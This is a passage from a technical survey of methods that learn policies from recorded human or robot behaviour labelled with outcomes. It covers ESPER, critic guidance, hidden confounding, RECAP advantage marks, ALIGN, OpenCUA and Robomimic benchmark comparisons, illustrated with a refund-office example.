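where $\alpha_x$ is the chance of reaching at least $g_x$. Filtering is therefore no protection against luck. It also has no guarantee for disputed claims if the threshold is higher than any of them ever scored, because their coverage is then zero. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to do better than filtering when the poor episodes still contain useful information about the task.

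### ESPER

Several methods are designed to remove luck from the number that the policy is conditioned on. Paster and colleagues illustrate the problem with three actions that the recorded player chooses equally often. The first wins 5 or loses 15 with equal probability. The second wins 1 or loses 6 with equal probability. The third always wins 1 and is the best choice. A policy conditioned on a return of 5 always takes the first action and loses 5 on average. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes the second action a third of the time, because that action sometimes wins 1 too, so the policy loses 0.17 on average.

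Paster and colleagues prove that a policy can reliably achieve a goal $z$ only if the goal carries no information about chance:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, z) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

Knowing $z$ should not improve a prediction of the next situation made from the history and the latest action. Audit marks fail this test because anyone told that a claim succeeded can predict the auditor's decision perfectly.

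Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes:

1. **Group the episodes.** One network assigns each episode to a group, while a second tries to predict the next situation from the group and the latest situation and action. The first is trained to make the second's predictions worse, which removes information about chance from the groups. It is also trained to make the group useful for predicting people's actions, since otherwise it could put every episode in a single group.
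2. **Average the returns.** A third network learns the average return of each group.
3. **Train the policy.** An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the returns that individual episodes achieved.

The disputed claims would ideally form two groups, one where the clerk phoned and one where the clerk guessed. Their averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so a policy asked for 0.9 always phones. For this to work, the second network must also be trained to predict the audit result, because the luck is in that result.

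Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to block the right-hand column 20% of the time, and some of the data came from a player who just stacked pieces there. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the player had to build a tile worth 128. The table gives each method's best score, where 1 is the highest possible.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
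|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 figure for return conditioning in Connect Four is doubtful, because elsewhere Paster and colleagues report that its average return is no more than 0.2. On 2048, return conditioning did not improve with twenty times as much data, as the theory predicts, while ESPER came closer to its targets.

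Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. ESPER also needs a good model of what happens next, which would be hard to learn for a conversation with an angry customer. It trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable, and different runs may produce different groups.

### Dichotomy of Control and critic guidance

*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) separates a policy's own actions, which it can control, from events it can't. It conditions the policy on a learned summary of the future and penalises the summary for containing information about those events. At run time, it samples summaries and uses a value function to choose the best. In theory, the resulting policy achieves the return it is conditioned on. The method did better than return conditioning in highly random tasks, but it still had difficulty with stitching.

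Wang, Yang and colleagues keep the Decision Transformer's ordinary return input and add a second network, called a critic, during training:

1. The critic learns to predict the mean and the spread of the return that follows each action.
2. The Decision Transformer proposes an action for the current situation and the recorded return.
3. The training loss penalises any difference between the proposed action and the recorded one, as in cloning. It also penalises the gap between the recorded return and the critic's average prediction for the proposed action.
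4. The weight on the second penalty rises from zero as training goes on.

A lucky guess on a disputed claim has a recorded return of 1, but the critic predicts only 0.1 for guessing. The second penalty therefore pushes the policy towards phoning, for which the critic predicts 0.9. Averaging outcomes in advantage-weighted regression corrects for luck in the same way. The first penalty limits how far the policy can move towards actions that the critic overrates.

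Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this on a task with the same structure as the courier example. They gave each method 10,000 samples and varied the probabilities. Plain cloning, filtered cloning and the Decision Transformer produced poor policies, while critic guidance and Dichotomy of Control produced policies close to the best possible.

On nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping, critic guidance raised the Decision Transformer's average score from 77.7 to 82.4. Most of that gain came from one hopping dataset. On the other eight, the average gain was only 1.6 points, and the new method had extra settings to tune. The simulated robots are nearly deterministic, so these scores reflect how well a method handles mediocre data more than how well it handles luck.

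### Choosing a new target at every step

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address stitching with a method called reinforced return-conditioned supervised learning. It trains a second model to estimate the highest return-to-go recorded from each situation, and conditions the policy on that estimate at every step instead of on the initial target minus the rewards received so far. They prove that in a deterministic task this does at least as well as choosing any initial target and subtracting rewards as they arrive.

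The improvement can be partial. For a telephone claim, the highest recorded return is 0, so the policy still asks for a photo only half the time. Once a photo arrives, the highest recorded return is 1 because app claims with photos passed, so the policy now looks at the photo. Its success rate rises from zero to 50%.

To get the rest, Liu and colleagues revise the recorded returns. They work backwards through each episode and replace a step's return-to-go with its reward plus the best return recorded from the next situation, if that sum is higher. Asking for a photo then has a return of 1, so the policy always asks and always succeeds. They prove that, in a deterministic task, $H - 1$ passes over the data are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions. They distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses returns already in the data or built in an earlier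 pass. The difference seems small, since both methods carry the value of later steps back to earlier ones.

The single-step version gets modest results where stitching matters most. On the nine robot datasets, the best version of the method with one fixed setting averaged 66.9, compared with 58.2 for Emmons and colleagues' network with the best of three fixed targets. But on two medium-sized mazes, where a robot must combine partial routes, the method scored at most 0.5 out of 100. Adding it to a Decision Transformer raised scores on those mazes from 0 to at most 3.4. Only a version that also used dynamic programming did well, scoring about 50 on the one medium-sized maze where Liu and colleagues tested it.

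The method also makes the problem of luck worse. In the gambling example with safe returns of 1, the highest recorded return is 3, so the policy would always gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random tasks remain an open theoretical problem for their approach. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) also works on better targets, using learned action values to guide return-conditioned policies.

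### Knowledge that the record leaves out

All of these repairs assume that the record includes whatever people based their decisions on. People often have information that isn't in the record, as Carla did when she approved a claim whose file she had read the day before.

Suppose the clerks skip the file only for customers they know. Out of 100 claims, 40 are from such customers, and 38 of these pass. The clerks read the file for the other 60, and 54 pass. The record doesn't show which customers the clerks knew, so skipping the file appears to work better than reading it, at 95% against 90%. But skipping the file would work only half the time for unfamiliar customers, and reading it would make no difference for familiar ones.

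| Policy | Files skipped | Success rate predicted from the record | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerks | 40% | 92% | 92% |
| Plain clone | 40% | 92% | 82% |
| Filtered clone | 41% | 92% | 82% |
| Advantage weighting, temperature 0.05 | 64% | 93% | 77% |
| Always skip | 100% | 95% | 68% |

The clone does worse than the clerks because it skips files at random. Advantage weighting makes the clone even worse, because it averages outcomes over customers it cannot distinguish and then favours skipping. ESPER would not help either, because it could sort the claims by whether the clerk read the file, find averages of 0.90 for reading and 0.95 for skipping, and always skip when asked for 0.95.

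Statisticians call this hidden confounding, which means that an unrecorded factor affects both the choice of action and the outcome. More data of the same kind can't solve it. The record has no examples of clerks skipping the file for an unfamiliar customer, so a policy that always skips could succeed anywhere from 38% to 98% of the time. For the same reason, a policy that always reads could succeed anywhere from 54% to 94% of the time. The ranges overlap, so the record alone cannot show which policy is better.

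A policy that sees its own earlier actions can make a related error. In the record, skipping the file is a sign that the clerk knew the customer. The policy's own decision to skip a file is no such sign, but the policy may treat it as one when predicting its next action, and approve a larger refund. Paster and colleagues cite work by Ortega and colleagues on such "delusions", which arise when a sequence model doesn't treat its own actions as interventions.

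Solving the problem requires information from outside the record. The most direct solution is to record what the clerks knew, for instance with a box they tick when they recognise a customer. The data would then show that clerks never skip the file for unfamiliar customers, and the learner would give that action a probability of zero in those cases. But the learner would need the same information at run time, when there may be no clerk to tick the box, so a customer's purchase history might have to serve as a substitute.

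The company could also have clerks approve a small random sample of claims without reading the file. Random selection makes skipping independent of familiarity, so about 68% of these claims would pass, and the company would learn how well skipping works for everyone. Sometimes an accident provides the same estimate, and economists call such an event an instrument. For example, if the filing system goes down for a day and clerks have to approve every claim unread, the company can use that day's audits, as long as the outage didn't affect the claims in any other way.

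Without an experiment or an instrument, the company has to make an assumption. Suppose it is confident that reading the file never lowers the success rate for either kind of customer. Then skipping can work at most 90% of the time for unfamiliar customers, so always skipping passes at most 92% of audits overall. Reading must work at least 95% of the time for familiar customers, so always reading passes at least 92%. Under this assumption, always reading is at least as good as always skipping, even though skipping looks better in the recorded outcomes.

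## Finding the mistakes inside an episode

Even when a record contains everything that people acted on, one label per episode gives little information about which step went wrong. Suppose a task has ten steps. A person has a 10% chance of slipping at each step, and every slip halves the chance that the episode succeeds. Episodes without slips always succeed. The overall success rate is $(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5)^{10} = 0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

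| Episodes | Share of steps that are slips | Share of episodes with at least one slip |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 65% |
| Successes | 5.3% | 42% |
| Failures | 17% | 100% |

A clone trained only on the successful episodes would slip on 5.3% of steps and succeed 77% of the time. That is a useful gain, but the filter discards two fifths of the data, and 83% of the discarded steps were sound. Filtering also doesn't reduce the rate of slips that people always repair, because these don't affect the outcome and so are as common among the successes as in the whole record.

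Removing failed episodes from robot data can help or hurt. Mei and colleagues found that a robot trained to cook hot dogs by cloning every episode succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 46% when it cloned only the successes, presumably because the failures contained a lot of good work. In spraying fruit trees, a robot that cloned every episode never succeeded, while one that cloned only the successes succeeded 14% of the time.

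Their remedy is to label each stage of a task, so that a good grasp still counts when the robot later drops the object. In the ten-step example, suppose a supervisor judges each half of the episode separately, and each slip cuts the chance that its half passes by 50%. Filtering by halves discards 23% of the steps instead of 40%, but slips still make up 5.3% of the steps that remain, because a half can pass despite a slip, just as an episode can. Finer labels of this kind save good data but don't make the kept data cleaner. For that, the learner has to average over many episodes.

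### Slips as drops in predicted success

A value function does this averaging. It learns from episode labels alone but predicts the chance of success at every step, so a slip appears as a sudden drop, even in an episode that goes on to succeed. In the example, the value is 0.60 before the first step. It rises to 0.63 if the person gets that step right and falls to 0.32 if they slip, so the advantages are +0.03 and −0.28.

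The learner can turn each advantage into a mark by comparing it with a threshold. With a threshold of zero, every slip in the example gets a negative mark and every sound step a positive one, even though nobody labelled the steps. An advantage-conditioned policy takes this mark as an extra input. It trains on all the steps, good and bad, and at run time the developer always sets the mark to "positive".

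This avoids choosing a target return, because even for a disputed claim, some way of handling it is better than average. With unlimited data, the policy is the same as one cloned from only the positively marked steps, just as conditioning on success gives the same policy as keeping only the successful episodes. Any benefit over deleting the negative steps has to come from what the network learns from them about the task in general.

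The marks can be wrong for several reasons, including the choice of threshold. If the developer sets it at the 30th percentile of advantage, all the slips in the example get negative marks, but so do sound steps that make up a fifth of the record. These sound steps all come after an earlier slip. Once a slip has halved the chance of success, getting the next step right adds only half as much to that chance as it otherwise would, so the step's advantage is smaller. A single threshold is therefore most likely to give sound steps negative marks in episodes that have already gone wrong.

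Rare slips are also hard to detect. If people make a particular slip at the first step in only 1% of episodes, 1,000 episodes contain about ten examples. The success rate in those ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the drop from 0.63 to 0.32 is only about two standard errors.

A value network that takes only the current screen as input can also misplace a mistake that isn't visible when it happens. Suppose a clerk copies the wrong account number and nothing on the screen looks unusual until the payment bounces three steps later. The network's value estimate will drop at the bounce, so the mistake will be attributed to whatever the clerk did just before it. *CUADebug* (2026) describes how the earliest causal error can come well before the visible failure in failed runs of computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate software through screenshots, mouse and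 keyboard. For each failed run, human experts recorded the root-cause step, the type of error, the evidence for it and a way to correct it, so that automatic debuggers could be checked against their judgement.

Islam's method for medicine and teaching starts with a ranking of whole episodes and uses Bayesian credit assignment to spread each episode's rank over its individual decisions. A separate score measures how critical each decision was by comparing what experts and non-experts did. On three sets of clinical records and one set of records from a tutoring system, this worked better than Islam's earlier method, which ranked only whole episodes.

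### RECAP

The most prominent use of advantage marks so far comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. In November 2025, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, introduced a method called RECAP and the robot model they trained with it. The model is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. After pre-training, each round of RECAP has three steps:

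1. Robots attempt the task. Human raters label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator may take over during some attempts to correct the robot.
2. A value network trains on all the data collected so far for the task.
3. The value network marks each action, and the policy trains on the actions and their marks.

The reward depends on the success label and the time taken:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

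where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. In a successful episode, the return-to-go is minus the number of steps left. Amin and colleagues rescale the values to lie between −1 and 0, using the longest episode of each task, because tasks differ greatly in length.

The value network predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of return, and the mean of this distribution is the value. It trains directly on the returns that episodes achieved, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a learned action-value function could do better in principle, but found this simpler approach very reliable. As in AWR, the values estimate the return if the recorded people and earlier policies carry on as before.

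The advantage of an action compares the prediction before it with the rewards and the new prediction $N$ steps later:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

If the network predicts 300 steps to completion and, 50 steps later, predicts 240, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction, so the advantage is $-50 - 240 + 300 = +10$. If the robot instead drops something during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 320, the advantage is −70.

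Slow work therefore counts as a mistake, which may or may not be what people want. In the refund office, reading the file raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, so under this reward it increases the expected return only if it takes fewer than $0.4 \times C_{\text{fail}}$ extra steps.

Amin and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task. In pre-training, it is the 30th percentile of the value network's predictions for that task. Actions above the threshold get the text "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". This text comes after the instruction and just before the actions, so it affects only how the model predicts actions.

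During training the mark is sometimes missing, so the same network also learns to act without one. At run time the two versions can be combined:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{positive})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

A guidance weight $\beta$ of 0 gives the plain clone, and 1 gives the policy conditioned on a positive mark. Higher weights exaggerate the difference between the two policies. Suppose 20% of slips and 90% of sound steps get a positive mark. In the ten-step example, the policy then slips 2.4% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 0.5% with $\beta = 2$. Amin and colleagues normally use 1 and adjust the threshold instead, because large weights can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

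### Whose mistakes RECAP removed

Pre-training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and robots, and the value network graded all of them. This is the part of RECAP closest to cleaning up a record of human behaviour. The grading seems to have helped, because after further training on good demonstrations of the target task, the model pre-trained with grades did better than one trained by ordinary imitation throughout.

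But when Amin and colleagues first trained the model on demonstrations of the target task, they marked every action positive, and this worked slightly better than grading the actions. They don't explain why. If nearly all of those demonstrations succeeded, the value network could only separate fast work from slow, and errors in its predictions may have outweighed the benefit of grading.

Most of the improvement on particular tasks came from the robots' own attempts. Adding these attempts and human corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections, and completions per hour rose by 50%. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Completions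 per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

In one experiment, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that outcome labels can remove a specific error. But the error was the robot's rather than a person's, and the robot could try the same shirt again hundreds of times, which a company with a fixed log of its clerks' work can't do.

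On the simpler laundry task, Amin and colleagues also compared ways of using the advantages. They trained on the same data with advantage-weighted regression and with a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Both fell far short of RECAP in completions per hour and struggled to improve on the policy the robot had before it practised. Advantage weighting reached a reasonable success rate but made the robot slow. PPO learned little because it needed a very tight limit on its updates to stay stable.

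Amin and colleagues argue that advantage weighting in effect throws away much of the data, while marks let the policy learn from all of it. But their comparison covers only one task and doesn't isolate this effect, because the advantage-weighted policy started from a model that wasn't pre-trained to use marks.

### Are human corrections always right?

RECAP marks every action in a human correction as positive, whatever the value network predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well. But they point out that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, and that corrections vary in quality and don't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice for the rest.

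A single mark for the whole action may be too crude. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *BEE* that human corrections tend to be consistent in some dimensions of a movement and variable in others. For example, an operator inserting a plug might always correct its height in the same way but approach at a different speed each time. Their method trains a network to predict both the correction and its variability in each dimension. The policy must then stay close to the human corrections in the consistent dimensions, but has more freedom to seek reward in the variable ones.

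Across three real tasks and one simulated one, this method succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. An older method, which replaces the model's proposal with the human's correction and treats all dimensions alike, reached 57.5% with the same amount of new data. The two methods differ in other respects, and both let the robot practise, so the gap doesn't directly measure the harm from uniform positive marks. On charging a phone, the older method succeeded 58.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the model it started from, but it reached 96.7% with about three times the data.

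### Predicting the marks directly

RECAP marks each action by subtracting an uncertain prediction at one moment from an uncertain prediction at another, then comparing the difference with a threshold. If each prediction has an independent error of 5 points, the difference has an error of about 7, so any action near the threshold can easily get the wrong mark. $\chi_0$, a robot-learning system from 2026, reduces the problem by feeding both moments to one network, which predicts the advantage between them given the stage of the task, but it still applies a threshold to that prediction.

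In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the mark itself. Given two frames from the same ordinary demonstration, the network learns to predict whether one comes more than 30 frames after the other. The recording gives the answer, so this needs no labels. To mark a new recording, the network compares each frame with the one 50 frames earlier. The mark is positive if the task seems to have moved forward by more than 30 frames' worth of progress. Pauses and backward movements get negative marks.

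This measures progress, which Wang, Qiu and colleagues distinguish from the quality of an action. It also assumes that ordinary demonstrations progress fairly steadily. The outcome label has almost no role here because all the episodes used to train the policy succeeded.

The data are more relevant to human mistakes than most. For each of two real tasks, stacking bowls and hanging a key, people recorded 100 standard demonstrations and 100 in which they deliberately made errors and tried again. Each policy was tested in 30 trials.

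| How the policy used the recordings | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned the standard demonstrations | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Cloned all the demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style marks, as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| $\chi_0$-style marks, as text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Direct marks, as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Direct marks, fed into the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

The RECAP and $\chi_0$ rows show results for re-implementations, which may not match the original systems' performance. With 30 trials, each figure has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 56.7% and 70.0% on the bowls could be due to chance. The full method's lead over plain cloning is much too large to be due to chance.

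The method in the last row changes only how the policy receives the mark. A mark given as text passes through the language part of the model and may have little effect by the time it reaches the part that generates movements. Wang, Qiu and colleagues instead use the mark to adjust the signals in every layer of that part. Kumar and colleagues needed a similar fix to stop their networks from ignoring the target return.

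Wang, Qiu and colleagues also checked the marks against held-out recordings in which annotators had labelled the frames after each deliberate error as negative. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of positive marks that were correct with the share of good frames that were marked positive. The direct method scored 87.5% on the bowls and 89.9% on the key, compared with 82.5% and 88.5% for RECAP-style marks and 82.3% and 83.3% for $\chi_0$-style marks. A method can score well on this measure without catching any mistakes, since marking every frame positive would score 95% if one frame in ten were bad.

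The robot trials are therefore better evidence, but they leave out an obvious comparison with a policy cloned from only the positively marked frames. Wang, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter could also keep useful recoveries, so it is unclear how much the policy gained from also training on the bad frames.

A mark can also carry more than one bit of information. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attach a short text to every step that describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how the movement should change. Task-specific rules generate the text from quantities such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper. A language model then learns from both good and bad demonstrations to predict the text from the situation and the action.

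The policy clones only the expert demonstrations, while the poor ones help teach the critic what bad actions look like. A penalty is added to the cloning loss when the policy's action makes the expert's critique less likely than the expert's own action does, and the penalty equals the difference. Yang and colleagues tested this on eight simulated tasks, including parking a car and inserting a peg, and report that the method beat imitation methods and offline reinforcement learning methods, including the Decision Transformer.

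The method requires someone to define progress and good actions in advance. This is manageable for parking a car, but if a company could write such rules for every decision its clerks make, it might not need to learn from their recorded behaviour.

### Marking steps in recordings of computer work

The refund office has more in common with AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 tasks that people recorded on their own computers. Wang, Wang and colleagues built it to train computer-use agents (*OpenCUA*, 2025). The recordings average 18.6 steps and cover more than 140 applications. Earlier projects required every step of a demonstration to be correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement because they argued that agents trained on perfect recordings don't learn to notice and repair errors. Enforcing it could also mean discarding most of the recordings. If people made a mistake on one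 step in ten, 86% of recordings of this length would contain at least one mistake.

A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares the screenshots before and after each action and labels the action correct, incorrect or redundant. If it labels the action incorrect or redundant, it also writes down why, and training skips that step. The explanation remains available when the model writes the reasoning for later steps. An agent can therefore learn from an example in which someone closes a menu they opened by mistake, without learning to open the wrong menu.

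Unlike a value function, this method relies on a model's judgement of single steps, so the marks don't depend on how the episode ended or require many similar episodes to average over. The model can also catch a mistake that the person corrected immediately. But the method works only if the model can distinguish a correct step from a wrong one. It would probably detect a click on the wrong button. It is less likely to detect the kind of mistake an audit reveals, such as a clerk approving a refund without first opening the customer's file, unless the instructions mention that step.

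An agent trained on 27,000 bare recordings completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. An agent trained on the same amount of data with the full recipe, which adds written reasoning to every step, completed 18.5%. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that the error-checking was an important part of the gain, but the recipe changed several other things too.

### Why some mistakes are worth keeping

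A clone makes mistakes of its own and has to recover from them. If every demonstration is flawless, the training data includes no situations that follow a mistake, such as a half-buttoned shirt or the wrong customer's file, and one error can lead to another. So there is a case for keeping episodes that contain mistakes, as long as the clone copies the repair and not the mistake.

Advantage marks don't always separate a mistake from its repair. Ana opened the wrong file, closed it and opened the right one. Suppose clerks open the wrong file one time in ten and always close it. Suppose also that each step loses one point, as in RECAP. Opening the wrong file then has an advantage of −2, because it wastes two steps. Opening the right one has an advantage of +0.22. Closing the wrong file has an advantage of 0, because it is no better than what clerks usually do at that point. With a threshold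 of zero, this correct repair gets a negative mark. A slightly lower threshold would make the mark positive.

Marks based on progress are more likely to be wrong when a mistake is being corrected. A robot that has put a lid on crookedly may have to lift it off before trying again, which looks like going backwards. ALIGN would probably mark that movement negative, though it would mark the second attempt positive. RECAP always marks human corrections positive, which avoids the problem when a person has taken over from the robot, but not when demonstrators correct their own mistakes.

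*RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these backward movements matter. Operators watched a partly trained robot and took over when it was about to fail. Usually, the operator would then continue the task from wherever the robot was. In RaC, the operator first returns the robot to a familiar position, then completes the current part of the task, which ends the episode. The policy trains on the operator's actions and on attempts that succeeded without help, but not on the robot's steps that led to the takeover.

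Hu and colleagues expect this to work because getting back to a good starting position is usually easier than doing the task. For example, a shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable positions, but the hanger fits into the collar in only a few. If an attempt works 60% of the time and the robot resets itself after 80% of its failures, allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to 85%.

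RaC successfully hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after five hours of human data. An earlier system had reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of expert demonstrations, but on a different robot and a somewhat different task. The comparisons on Hu and colleagues' own robot are more reliable. In those, RaC needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations to hang shirts equally well, and it did better than the usual kind of takeover on all three real tasks.

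Success rates also rose with the number of recoveries the robot made. This correlation is weaker evidence, because the policies that recovered more often came from later rounds and had also trained on more data.

RaC and ALIGN suggest that how a learner uses the repairs matters. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues cloned the recordings with deliberate errors along with the clean ones, performance barely changed, perhaps because the policy learned the errors as well as the repairs. RaC left the errors out and ALIGN marked them, and both did much better than cloning. Neither result shows whether an error has any value beyond the repair that follows it. Testing that would require training an ALIGN policy with marks on the clean demonstrations alone.

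Another difficulty with having only a log of past work is that it shows people repairing their own mistakes, while a clone makes different ones. Hu and colleagues doubted that staged failures would resemble real ones, so they collected takeovers from a running policy. Repairs may also be scarce. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations by human operators, only 3.68% of episodes contained a return to an earlier position.

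## How these methods perform on data recorded from people

Most of the comparisons so far used data that machines generated, or robots that could practise. In 2021 Mandlekar and colleagues tested several of the same methods using only recordings of people, and later studies still use their collection, Robomimic. Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations of most tasks, steering simulated robot arms with smartphones while they watched a video stream, some from thousands of miles away. The collection labels the two experienced operators "better", the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse".

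### Value-based methods against cloning

The strongest pure value-based method in the 2021 comparison was batch-constrained Q-learning. It learns action values by bootstrapping, using only actions proposed by a second network that imitates the recorded behaviour. At run time it takes the proposed action with the highest predicted value. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Recordings | Plain clone | Clone with memory | Batch-constrained Q-learning |
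|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, machine-generated | 65 | 71 | 91 |
| Moving a can, machine-generated | 65 | 69 | 75 |
| Moving a can, six people | 86 | 100 | 63 |
| Fitting a square nut, six people | 53 | 78 | 14 |
| Two-armed transport, six people | 11 | 65 | 3 |

The method beat both clones on the machine's recordings and lost to both on people's. (Lifting a cube was so easy from human data that all three reached 100%.)

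The human and machine recordings differ in several ways, so the table doesn't show which difference matters. The machine's episodes came from an agent at successive stages of its training, and at most of those stages it almost never succeeded, so a value network had plenty of failures to learn from. The machine dataset was also much larger, with 3,900 episodes of the can task compared with 300 from people. Batch-constrained Q-learning also had no memory, which matters more for people's recordings than for the agent's.

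### A success and a failure from every start

Robomimic's Can-Paired dataset seems well suited to outcome labels. An experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, putting the can in the correct bin in one and deliberately tossing it away after picking it up in the other. The movements are similar until the robot has grasped the can, so a learner only has to learn which of two continuations earns the reward.

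Plain cloning succeeded 64% of the time, cloning with memory 70%, batch-constrained Q-learning 45%, and conservative Q-learning 6%. IRIS, which combines memory with value estimates, had the highest success rate, 75%.

These scores, including the clones', are inflated because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy at 40 points during training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best result. A perfect clone of this record would toss the can half the time and so succeed 50% of the time, but the best of 40 independent tests of it would come out at about 65% by luck. So the plain clone's 64% is roughly what we should expect from a learner that copies both behaviours equally.

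The 6% for conservative Q-learning is weak evidence about human data in particular, because the same method scored 1% on the machine-generated recordings of the can task.

The comparison doesn't include filtered cloning. All 100 tosses are labelled as failures, so a filter would delete them and leave 100 good demonstrations. Cloning with memory was nearly perfect on a different set of 100 successful can demonstrations, also by an experienced operator, and this is the closest available result. It seems very likely that filtered cloning, the simplest use of the labels, would have beaten every method in that row of results. But a deliberate toss is about the easiest mistake to filter out, because it always ruins the outcome and nothing else in the episode is wrong.

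### When every demonstration succeeds

A filter can remove much less from the six operators' ordinary demonstrations, because they probably all succeeded. Bhargava and colleagues describe the rewards in these recordings as fixed. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, mention that the recordings continue for some steps after success. If there are no failures, a success filter keeps all 300 demonstrations, so the filtered clone is the same as the plain clone. Conditioning on success doesn't help either, because the extra input has the same value throughout training.

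The operators do differ in how long they take. On the square nut, the better pair averaged 185 steps (about 9 seconds), the okay pair 265 (13 seconds) and the worse pair 357 (18 seconds). Success labels can reflect this difference if the learner discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a success after 185 steps is worth 0.16 at the start of the episode and a success after 357 steps is worth 0.03. A missed grasp then lowers the return because it wastes time, but moving slowly and carefully also lowers it, and the two can't be told apart from the label.

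Bhargava and colleagues used the length of a demonstration as a stand-in for its quality and trained three methods on eight groupings of the human demonstrations. The table shows success rates, averaged over three tasks, for five of the groupings.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations per task | Average steps | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
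| One experienced operator | 200 | 105 | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Better pair | 100 | 133 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 80.2 |
| Better and okay pairs | 200 | 156 | 65.3 | 39.3 | 82.2 |
| All six | 300 | 194 | 72.2 | 26.5 | 79.6 |
| Worse pair | 100 | 269 | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |

Cloning performed best in all eight groupings. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that longer demonstrations hurt all three methods to a similar degree, but the number of demonstrations changed too, and that seems to matter a good deal. The Decision Transformer did much better with data from all six operators than with data from the better pair alone, even though the average demonstration in the full set was almost 50% longer.

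They explain cloning's lead by saying that the data are good enough to imitate but too few for a transformer, which fits the table. They also gave the Decision Transformer only one step of history on these tasks. With no useful history and a return that never varied, it was effectively a clone with a larger network.

In another test they added an equal amount of random behaviour to the single experienced operator's demonstrations. Now the Decision Transformer did best and the plain clone did badly. The good demonstrations hadn't changed, but the labels finally had something to separate them from. (A success filter would presumably have removed most of the random data too, but the test didn't include one.)

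### What deleting the weaker operators costs

If outcome labels can't rank the demonstrations, a developer might use the operators' grades and drop the worse pair's demonstrations. Whether this helps on the square nut task depends on the learner. Plain cloning succeeded 59% of the time when trained on the better pair's 100 demonstrations, but only 47% once Mandlekar and colleagues added the worse pair's 100. The same addition raised the success rate of cloning with memory from 66% to 73%.

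Memory may help here, as it seemed to in the Atari games, by showing the policy whose style it is following. The form of the output also matters. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced an output that can represent several possible actions with one that gives a single action, performance dropped significantly on the six operators' data, with a relative drop of 58% on the two-armed task.

A rise from 66% to 73% over three training runs would be weak evidence by itself, but Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 24 runs. They took sets of 12, 16, 32 and 40 better demonstrations and doubled each set by adding an equal number of worse ones. Success rose in all four cases, by more than the variation between runs could explain.

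More good data would be better still. Cloning with memory reached 84% on the square nut with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, so replacing the worse pair's demonstrations with better ones is worth considering where possible. Deleting them without replacing them is likely to lower the success rate, at least for a learner with memory.

### How many weak demonstrations equal a good one

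Guo and colleagues turn this trade-off into an exchange rate. They trained recurrent clones on sets of different sizes, in which a share $p$ of the demonstrations came from the worse pair, and fitted parallel lines to the results:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{success})}{1 - P(\text{success})} = c_p + \beta \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The horizontal gap between two lines shows how many times larger one set must be to match the other:

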